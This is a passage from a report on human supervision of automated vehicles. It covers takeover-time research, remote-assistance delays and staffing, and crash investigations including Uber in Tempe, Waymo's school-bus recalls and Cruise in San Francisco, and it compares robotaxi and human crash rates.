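| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Doing a visual task without holding a device | 0.29 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Warning by sound instead of by sight alone | 1.41 s faster |

The results for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies. Drivers with more time available take longer to take over because they check their mirrors or adjust their position first, so a slow takeover can be a careful one. A fast takeover can also end in a dangerous swerve. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend giving drivers enough time instead of trying to make them faster.

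The average takeover time is also a poor guide to crashes, which come from the slowest responses. Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with an average of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds. About 0.7% of drivers would then take more than seven seconds. If a fleet of Level 3 cars made 1,000 takeover requests a day, each with seven seconds' notice, about seven drivers a day would respond too late. The true number could be higher, because a curve fitted to data from alert volunteers doesn't account for drivers who have fallen asleep.

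At Level 2, the driver often gets no request to take over. Lee and colleagues tested this situation with 48 drivers in a motion simulator at the University of Leeds. The drivers went through a town at 30 mph, either driving manually or with their hands off the wheel while the car steered and held its speed. The researchers told them the car could not detect hazards. In each drive, pedestrians approached the road and oncoming cars prepared to turn across it, and half of these hazards developed into conflicts.

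Drivers first looked at the hazards about equally early whether the automation was on or they were driving by hand. In one case, when a pedestrian stopped at the kerb, they looked half a second earlier with the automation on. But when a hazard developed, they braked or steered 0.64 to 1.05 seconds later with the automation on than when driving by hand. At 30 mph, a car travels 14 metres in 1.05 seconds, which is more than the 13 metres it needs to stop when braking at 7 m/s².

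In manual driving, people often eased off the accelerator or moved over before a pedestrian had stepped out. With automation, they tended to wait until the danger was immediate. The measured delay includes the time spent deciding to act and getting hands and feet to the controls, so the study can't establish how much of it came from understanding the danger late. The results are still strong evidence that seeing a hazard early doesn't guarantee an early response, even in drivers who know that the car won't respond for them.

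### Delay in remote driving

A remote driver has the same human delays, and the data link also delays the video of the road and the steering commands. In tests over a real wireless network, *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) measured delays of about 100 milliseconds from the operator to the vehicle and 300 from the vehicle to the operator. A car at 65 mph would travel almost 12 metres in the combined 0.4 seconds, not counting the operator's reaction time.

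Delay also makes steering harder, because the operator is correcting an error that has since changed. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) tested people driving a mobile robot with several different delays. Their speed and accuracy first became significantly worse when the delay increased from 200 to 300 milliseconds. This result doesn't establish a safe limit for cars, because a small experiment can easily miss a minor decline at shorter delays, and the same delay matters more in a faster vehicle.

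*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) tested a remotely driven vehicle over a 5G mobile network. The delay before the vehicle carried out a steering command was usually short but reached 750 milliseconds, partly because of the steering system itself. The researchers considered the vehicle safe only below 20 km/h, a speed at which it would travel about four metres during the longest delay. This limit is a judgement based on 250 seconds of driving data, but it is sensible, because at 105 km/h (65 mph) the vehicle would travel 22 metres before it began to turn.

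### What simulators cannot show

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. Simulators let researchers stage emergencies that would be unethical on a road. For example, *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes an experiment in which drivers could sleep in a reclined seat until the car woke them and gave them 30 seconds to take over. But people may respond more slowly in a simulator than they would on a road, because they know they can't be hurt.

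The opposite bias is probably more serious. Participants know that researchers invited them to see what happens when something goes wrong. George and colleagues included a silent failure in every automated trial, so their drivers faced one about every 103 seconds of automated driving. They also warned the drivers that the system might cause collisions. The participants in Leeds met a potential hazard about once a minute. People who expect trouble that often are much better prepared than someone on their two-hundredth uneventful commute.

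Realistic failure rates are impractical in a laboratory. If a system makes one dangerous error in 300 hours, 24 participants would have to drive for a total of 7,200 hours to experience an average of one error each. Experiments therefore can't measure how many errors people miss when errors are that rare. A 90-minute visit also can't reproduce the trust that builds up over months.

Average takeover times can also leave out the worst performances, because Zhang and colleagues point out that they exclude drivers who never responded. Samples are often narrow. The Delft participants, for example, were students and researchers aged 23 to 36. Comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than the times themselves. For example, holding a phone almost certainly delays takeovers on a real road, but not necessarily by 1.33 seconds.

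Test tracks and road studies fill some of these gaps. The Volvo track experiments used real cars and gave drivers half an hour without a failure. The month-long road studies recorded how drivers' habits changed, but the researchers couldn't stage an emergency to find out how much harm those habits do.

### When better automation makes a car less safe

If e is the number of dangerous errors the software makes per hour, and m is the share of them that the supervisor fails to prevent, the rate of unprevented errors is

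u = e × m

Bainbridge's argument implies that the share of errors people miss (m) rises as the error rate (e) falls, because people who see fewer errors get less practice and pay less attention. Suppose a car makes one dangerous error every 100 hours and its driver misses 1% of them, so that an unprevented error happens once every 10,000 hours. An update then reduces the car's errors to one every 300 hours. A person who drives for an hour a day now encounters an error about every ten months instead of every three, and gradually stops watching closely. If the share of missed errors rises to 10%, an unprevented error happens once every 3,000 hours, which is more than three times as often as before the update, even though the software makes a third as many errors.

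| Case | Dangerous errors | Share missed | Unprevented errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 1 in 100 hours | 1% | 1 in 10,000 hours |
| Better software, inattentive driver | 1 in 300 hours | 10% | 1 in 3,000 hours |
| Better software, fairly attentive driver | 1 in 300 hours | 2% | 1 in 15,000 hours |
| Much better software, inattentive driver | 1 in 2,000 hours | 10% | 1 in 20,000 hours |
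| Excellent software, no supervisor | 1 in 20,000 hours | 100% | 1 in 20,000 hours |

Better automation makes the car safer if it cuts errors by a larger factor than it raises the share of errors the driver misses. In this example, that share grew tenfold, so the update would have had to cut errors to fewer than one in 1,000 hours. Once the software makes fewer than one error in 10,000 hours, the car is safer than it was before the update even if the driver misses every error. The most dangerous stage is therefore likely to be in the middle, when the software is reliable enough that the driver stops paying close attention but still makes too many errors to drive unsupervised.

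These numbers are illustrative. The experiments support the direction of the effect, but none shows that a threefold improvement in software would make people miss ten times as many errors. The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful and leaves out harm the supervisor causes, for example by swerving to avoid something the car was already handling. Still, it shows why a company claiming that a supervised car has become safer needs evidence about the driver as well as a falling error rate.

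A supervisor can miss an error in several ways, so fixing one of them only partly reduces the share missed. If a driver isn't looking during 5% of errors, doesn't understand 3% of those that remain, and acts too late on 2% of the rest, the driver misses about 10% overall (1 − 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98). An eye-tracking camera that halved the first of these rates would cut the total to about 7%. To do much better, the developer would also need to make the car's limits more obvious and give the driver more time.

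### Where supervision can work

The private owner of a Level 2 car is close to the worst possible supervisor, with no training, no limit on hours and often a phone within reach. Companies that employ safety drivers can train them, limit their hours and keep phones out of reach.

Practice helps, since people took control a full second faster the second time. Breaks help too. Suppose a safety driver misses 2% of errors in the first half-hour and 10% after that. Over a two-hour shift, the driver misses an average of 8%. If two drivers swap every half-hour and each recovers fully, as Mackworth's participants did, they miss 2%, a quarter as many. But the company has to pay two people to watch one car, which probably makes sense only during testing.

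Employers can also use cameras that alert a manager when a driver looks away. The manager can then intervene in a way that a private owner would never accept from a carmaker. Mackworth's telephone message suggests that such contact could restore attention as well as punish lapses. Staging false errors to keep drivers alert is riskier. Bainbridge warned that people stop trusting a system if its operators artificially raise its failure rate.

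There is some evidence that trained supervisors catch real mistakes. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed 183 occasions in Las Vegas on which a safety driver in the car intervened because of how a remote driver was driving. The safety drivers clearly prevented some trouble, but the number of interventions doesn't measure how many mistakes they missed. Trained supervisors don't prevent every crash, though. IIHS counted 25 Waymo crashes between 2021 and 2024 that happened while someone was supervising the automation and were serious enough for a person to report to the police, but it had no mileage data to calculate a rate.

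Supervision is most useful when the person has minutes to decide. The crew of an airliner gliding from cruising height can diagnose a fault, consult each other and choose a runway. A remote assistant can study the scene around a car that has already stopped, provided that the car detected the problem and requested help. In such cases, the supervisor doesn't need fast reactions or unbroken attention, and slow, flexible judgement is an advantage. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers treat variation in human performance as a liability when it is an indispensable asset. The main reason to keep a supervisor is that a person can improvise in a situation that no designer foresaw, but a driver with two seconds to avoid a stationary car has little chance to do so.

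## What crash investigations and recalls found

Crash investigations can show how a supervisor copes in a fatal crash, which researchers can't stage. Investigators can reconstruct the crash from the vehicle's logs, its cameras and the company's records. In the US, the NTSB chooses which cases to investigate and issues non-binding recommendations, while NHTSA can demand a recall. When a company recalls driving software, it files a report on the defect and the remedy, and normally fixes the cars with a software update.

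### Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test an automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what the car recorded:

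| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
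| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path; too late to steer around it; one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | Pause ends; alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
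| 0.02 | 39 mph | | Safety driver takes the wheel |

The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, but later steps failed. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions. Without them it could not calculate her speed, so it treated her as stationary. When it kept one classification long enough to build up a new history, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It could predict that someone would cross the road outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

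The one-second pause was deliberate. Uber's engineers defined an emergency as one that required deceleration above 7 m/s², or deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for a second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, without alerting the driver. Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake violently for no reason. If the car could no longer avoid the collision after the pause, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

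The limit on how fast braking could build up mattered as well as the pause. At 5 m/s³, the car needed more than a second to reach full braking. A simple calculation suggests that if it had started braking within its limits 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit the woman at about 34 mph. With the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 22 mph. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, the risk of death is 19% at 35 mph and 1% at 20 mph.

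Uber relied on the safety driver to deal with emergencies. She looked down towards the centre console six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Her video streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The woman was 350 feet away when the radar first detected her, and nothing blocked the driver's view. A driver at 45 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 195 feet to stop, so someone watching the road could probably have stopped even if they had started reacting only 2.9 seconds before impact. In a night-time test at the site, a police officer driving the same SUV could see a stand-in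 for the pedestrian from 637 feet, although the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. Uber's share of the responsibility looks large. It banned phone use and gave the driver three weeks of training, which covered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. But she had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, the kind of long, uneventful monitoring in which research shows attention tends to lapse. Uber seldom checked its in-car videos unless someone had reported a driver, and investigators found no sign that it had ever checked hers. It had caught 18 other drivers breaking the phone rule in under a year.

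A few months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars with the same staff. The second person had mainly logged unusual events, and a new tablet made that simple enough for the driver to do. A colleague in the next seat would have made it much harder for the driver to watch television, even if the colleague's job didn't include watching the road.

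The SUV also came with Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking. Uber had these switched off during automated driving because the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results may be optimistic, since Volvo assumed perfect sensors and its system was designed to detect pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, about the speed of the car. Uber could have solved the conflict before the crash, since afterward it changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on.

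Uber also put a second person back in its cars, removed the pause and made the software keep an object's history when it reclassified the object. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. The simulation was a weak test because the engineers already knew which case the software had to pass.

The NTSB asked NHTSA to require safety assessments from companies that test such vehicles, and to evaluate those assessments. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* lists both among the requests for which the NTSB found NHTSA's response unacceptable.

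### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on an expressway in Anhui province, China. Its driver had much less time to react than the driver in Tempe, who had more than five seconds and didn't use them. According to data Xiaomi published, the car's driver-assistance system was running at 116 km/h when the car reached roadworks that closed its lane and sent traffic onto the opposite carriageway. The system detected an obstacle, gave a warning and began to slow the car. The driver took over about a second later, steered and braked. The car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h, and three people died.

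According to Xiaomi's timeline, the car crashed two to four seconds after the warning. At 116 km/h, a car travels 64 metres in two seconds, but it needs 74 metres to stop even if the driver immediately brakes at 7 m/s². With four seconds, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have had only a slim chance of stopping in time.

Earlier in the trip, the system had warned the driver about distraction and about keeping hands on the wheel, so the driver may not have been fully attentive. But even an attentive driver would have had to recognise the diversion before the car did, and then decide that the car would not handle it. Drivers in Volvo's track experiments often failed at the second step. Xiaomi also said that the emergency braking on this version of the car did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers, so there was no automatic backup.

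In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a recall of 116,887 Xiaomi SU7s because their motorway driving assistance could fail to recognise, warn of or handle some extreme situations. Xiaomi issued a software update to address the problem.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at about 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot, a conventional system with no learned components, disconnected as its designers intended, and the crew took over. They had minutes rather than seconds to respond, but the aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

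The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, found in its 2012 final report that the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up and the aircraft had climbed until its wings could no longer hold it up. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. Usable airspeed readings returned within about a minute. The captain, who had been resting, came back to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not identify the problem either.

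The BEA concluded that the crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled. They had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The stall warning was also misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell too low for the computers to accept and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response.

The crash fits Bainbridge's argument closely, because the autopilot had given the pilots little chance to practise the skill they suddenly needed. Recovery also became much harder as the aircraft fell, which made the four minutes less useful. Extra time helps a supervisor only if they can identify the problem while they can still correct it.

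### Waymo and stopped school buses

Unlike the driver in Anhui, remote supervisors often have time to think, because the car has stopped before they become involved. However, they have only the information the car sends them.

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and along its other side. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The agency reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had probably happened before, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

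Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) why its cars sometimes drove on instead of stopping for school buses. It had designed them to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it released software that used a new method to predict what other road users would do. After the update, a car stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path. The rule about priority vehicles had not caused this problem with the earlier software, and the engineers had not meant the update to change what the cars did when stopping for a school bus.

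Waymo's monitoring detected an event on 22 September that the company later identified as the first. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo installed a fix on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after that first known event. The cars stayed in service throughout. Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It reported 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

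The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 school bus passing violations by Waymo taxis. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of them came after a letter from Waymo, dated 5 November, about its software updates. The rollout began that day, so some cars may still have had the old software, and those five violations are not clear evidence that the fix failed. Later violations are stronger evidence. The district had documented 23 by the time the NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026, according to Education Week (2026), and a spokesperson said they had continued after the recall.

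Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman roughly estimates that their record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Public data can't settle this. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites a survey estimate of 39.3 million illegal passes in a year, or about 12 for every million miles that Americans drive. Waymo's 19 violations in Austin would match that rate if its cars had driven about 1.6 million miles there over the same period. But many of those miles would have been at night or at weekends, when no school buses are out. A fair comparison would count how often each kind of driver meets a stopped school bus, and nobody has published that number for Waymo.

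The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools during pick-up and drop-off times. Koopman says Waymo refused, and points out that the company could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking software to avoid the buses.

### The wrong answer in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one of the January incidents, which involved a remote assistant. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin with its lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus.

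The Waymo stopped correctly for the school bus and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove past. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and because of that answer the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers.

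The car was stationary and could have waited until the bus left, so lack of time does not explain the mistake. The NTSB has not said why the assistant answered "No". The picture may have been unclear, or the assistant may have misread it or hurried. A wrong "Yes" would have briefly delayed the car, but a wrong "No" could have put it in the path of a child. At an error rate of 1%, assistants would give about ten wrong answers per 1,000 such questions, and a car that acts on a single "No" has no protection if that answer is wrong. Waymo could have required a second assistant to confirm any answer that allowed a car to pass a bus.

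### Whether the school bus fix worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether an earlier remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed. The agency will also try to determine what caused the later incidents.

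The fix did not end the violations, but the later incidents don't show that it had no effect. The fault was active for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, while roughly 36 school weeks passed between the repair and the start of the query. If there were ten incidents in the first period and 12 in the second, most would have happened after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by 70%. Growth in Waymo's fleet would make the improvement per mile even larger. The later incidents may also have other causes. In the Austin event, the car stayed stopped until a person gave it the wrong answer, which the software fault in the recall report does not explain.

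Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that it has made "significant improvements" and has received no citations since March. If true, the lack of citations is fairly good evidence of improvement in Austin, where all 519 of the school district's buses have carried cameras since 2024, according to School Transportation News. It is much weaker evidence in a city where a violation comes to light only if a bystander films it.

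### What companies disclosed about remote assistance

The Austin event became an example in a wider inquiry by Senator Edward Markey. In February 2026, he sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about the people who assist their vehicles remotely. None of the seven would disclose how often its staff intervene, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

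Staffing gives only a loose upper limit on how many requests for help remote assistants handle. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars. If each request took a minute, they could handle at most 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 per car. The true number could be far lower, but 70 people can't watch 3,000 cars continuously.

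The companies gave these figures for the one-way delay between vehicle and assistant:

| Company | Usual delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | Not reported |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 ms | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not reported |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 ms |
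| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Markey's office treats these delays as a serious risk and cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds made remote driving dangerous. But most of these remote staff don't drive the cars, and a quarter of a second hardly matters when they are telling a stationary car whether a road is closed. Delay matters more for Tesla, which told Markey that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph. At that speed, a car moves about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

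The report also objects that about half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and need only a local driving licence. These assistants may well know less about US traffic rules, including those for school buses. The Austin event is poor evidence of this, though, because the assistant involved was in Michigan. A 150-millisecond delay would not explain that assistant's answer either, because the bus had been stopped long enough for several cars to pass it.

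All seven companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo wrote that its system "can also reject" suggestions. This safeguard works when the car has its own evidence that the advice is wrong, such as a pedestrian in the suggested path. It is much weaker when the car requests help because it can't identify something. The car then has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer, and in Austin it acted on one.

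Several companies also said a car that loses contact with its assistants will usually pull over and stop. This protects against a broken connection, but stopped cars can obstruct emergency responders. School Bus Fleet describes a blackout in San Francisco in which hundreds of Waymos stalled at intersections and blocked emergency vehicles. In Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo. An event that leaves many cars needing help at once could also overwhelm the staff. If 1,000 cars requested help at the same time and each request took a minute, 70 assistants would need about 14 minutes to answer them all.

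### Cruise in San Francisco

Some failures happen too quickly for anyone to help. At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then drove towards the side of the road with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

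Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after some kinds of collision so they wouldn't block the road. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. A camera on the car recorded the woman's legs, but the software did not track her. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar crash.

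A human driver who had just hit someone would almost certainly have stayed put or got out to look. A remote assistant had no realistic chance to intervene. At a steady 7 mph, a car covers 20 feet in two seconds. This car took somewhat longer because it started from rest, but the assistant would still have had only a few seconds to receive the video, understand it and send a command. The case also shows that moving to the roadside to reach a minimal risk condition is safer than stopping in traffic only if the software has correctly detected what is around and beneath the car.

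California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise later admitted that it had submitted a false report to federal investigators, which left out the most important fact, the dragging. Investigators depend heavily on the company involved for data about a crash.

### Waymo in freeway construction zones

In spring 2026, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times. The company describes the events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026):

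- **11 and 19 April:** Six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how its operation identified and responded to closures.
- **18 May:** Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.
- **8 June:** Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles.
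- **16 to 29 June:** Waymo installed new software on every vehicle capable of driverless operation. It began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

Waymo attributes the defect to software that did not always recognise construction zones and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. For example, a car might move away from a slow truck and through a gap in a line of cones. The remedy improves recognition of construction zones, gives them a higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also expanded what remote assistance can do once a car is inside a zone.

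Waymo's measures after the Phoenix events did not prevent the Bay Area events. A list of planned closures can keep cars out of zones the company knows about, but it can't correct a planner that steers between cones. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so this fault, unlike the school bus fault, probably did not arrive with a single update. Cars may have had it for years without encountering the conditions that exposed it.

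Remote assistance could do little to keep the cars out of construction zones. If a car's software does not recognise a zone, nothing prompts it to request help. Even if it does request help, a car at 65 mph travels about 290 metres in the ten seconds an assistant spends studying the scene. Slowing the car automatically is the most useful part of the remedy because it gives both the software and the assistant more time.

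Driverless vehicles were back on California's freeways for less than five months before the state's ban in November, which resulted from the incursion near Burlingame. Every driverless vehicle had received the June remedy by then, so it did not solve the whole problem.

Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) lists earlier recalls over similarly specific situations involving towed vehicles, poles and flooded roads. The flood recall covered about 3,800 cars and came after an empty Waymo drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio in April 2026. A software update can correct such a fault in a whole fleet within days, whereas human drivers learn mostly from their own mistakes.

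### What the cases share

In most of these cases, the machine detected something important but misinterpreted it. Uber's sensors tracked the woman for more than five seconds. Cruise's software registered a collision but misclassified it. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for school buses before driving on. The failures came from how the software interpreted the readings or what engineers had programmed it to do next, so better sensors alone would not have prevented any of them.

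Several of the harmful actions also came from sensible rules. Uber wanted to prevent needless emergency braking, Cruise wanted its cars out of traffic after a collision, and Waymo wanted its cars to make way for buses and keep clear of freeway hazards. Each rule probably improved ordinary driving, but it became dangerous when something else mattered more and the software either did not recognise the situation or gave it too little weight.

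The human backup often depended on the part that had failed. Uber's alert sounded only after the software had detected the emergency and waited a second. A Waymo requests help only when its software detects a problem. An independent backup, such as Volvo's emergency braking, can respond even when the main system has misinterpreted the scene. Such failures can also happen without learned software, as they did when the Air France crew had to rely on instruments affected by the original fault.

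### Why the cases cannot give rates

Investigators choose these cases because something went wrong, so drivers who brake in time rarely appear in an NTSB report. If safety drivers in one fleet catch 99% of dangerous errors and those in another catch 50%, every crash file from either fleet will still describe a driver who missed an error, because only missed errors turn into crashes. The Tempe crash shows that a trained safety driver can miss a pedestrian on a lit road, but not how often this happens.

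The number of known cases also depends on who is recording. Koopman notes that the school bus reports came mainly from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras. If a city had 20 violations and relied on bystanders who filmed one in ten, its record would show only two. Waymo appears in so many of these cases partly because it runs the largest US robotaxi fleet. A company that doubled its mileage and cut its error rate by a third would still have more incidents to report.

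Seven companies say that their cars will ignore dangerous advice from assistants. A single car that follows such advice past a school bus is enough to show that this safeguard can fail. To estimate how often it fails, a researcher would need to know how many wrong answers assistants gave and how many of those the cars rejected. The companies have not released even the number of requests, and according to Bot Mutiny, NHTSA's filing marks the total number of Waymo's school bus incidents as confidential.

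## What the crash records of deployed fleets show

A crash rate is the number of crashes of a given kind divided by the distance a fleet drove. Since 2021, companies that run automated vehicles on US public roads have had to report crashes to NHTSA under its Standing General Order, but no national rule requires them to report mileage. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, while other operators publish little or none, so nearly all the evidence on crash rates comes from Waymo.

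### How to build a fair comparison

To compare a fleet with human drivers, researchers divide each group's crashes by the miles it drove in the same places. Making the two counts measure the same thing is harder than the division.

Companies and human drivers report very different events. Until June 2025, the federal order covered contacts so slight that hardly any driver would report them. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, cites the report of a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those. According to IIHS, about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

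The threshold for counting a crash can reverse the comparison between driverless cars and human drivers. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo reported 372 driverless crashes on public roads in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate looks 83% higher. If researchers count only the 64 Waymo crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, its rate falls to 1.28 per million miles and looks 68% lower than the human rate.

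Researchers also have to count crashed vehicles instead of collisions. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one collision in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles, and a fleet's record is comparable only with the second rate. Waymo puts the national rates for 2022 at 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company that compared its fleet with the lower figure would make its cars look about 1.7 times as bad as they should. The human baseline of 2.1 per million miles in Chen and colleagues counts each collision once, so it is unsuitable for judging a single fleet.

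Comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers must also account for the roads they use. City centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs, and motorways have fewer than city streets. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If they do a quarter of their driving downtown, their average is three. A robotaxi fleet that does three quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a human rate of five.

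### The IIHS study

Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. After accounting for duplicates and updates, they had 977 incidents. They then removed about a quarter because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving, or the event did not amount to a crash. That left 736 crashes across all operators.

The three researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it, ignoring the cost of the sensors. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these. The figures for human drivers came from police records and federal mileage estimates for the same urban areas, excluding motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time.

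| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

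The 95% confidence interval for the overall difference runs from 60% to 75% lower. It doesn't include the uncertainty from the judgements about reporting, but Teoh and colleagues counted every "maybe", which was the less favourable choice for Waymo. With only the 25 definite cases, Waymo's rate would be 88% below the human rate.

The Austin result is too uncertain to show whether the fleet crashes more or less often than human drivers. Two crashes in 555,000 miles are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate.

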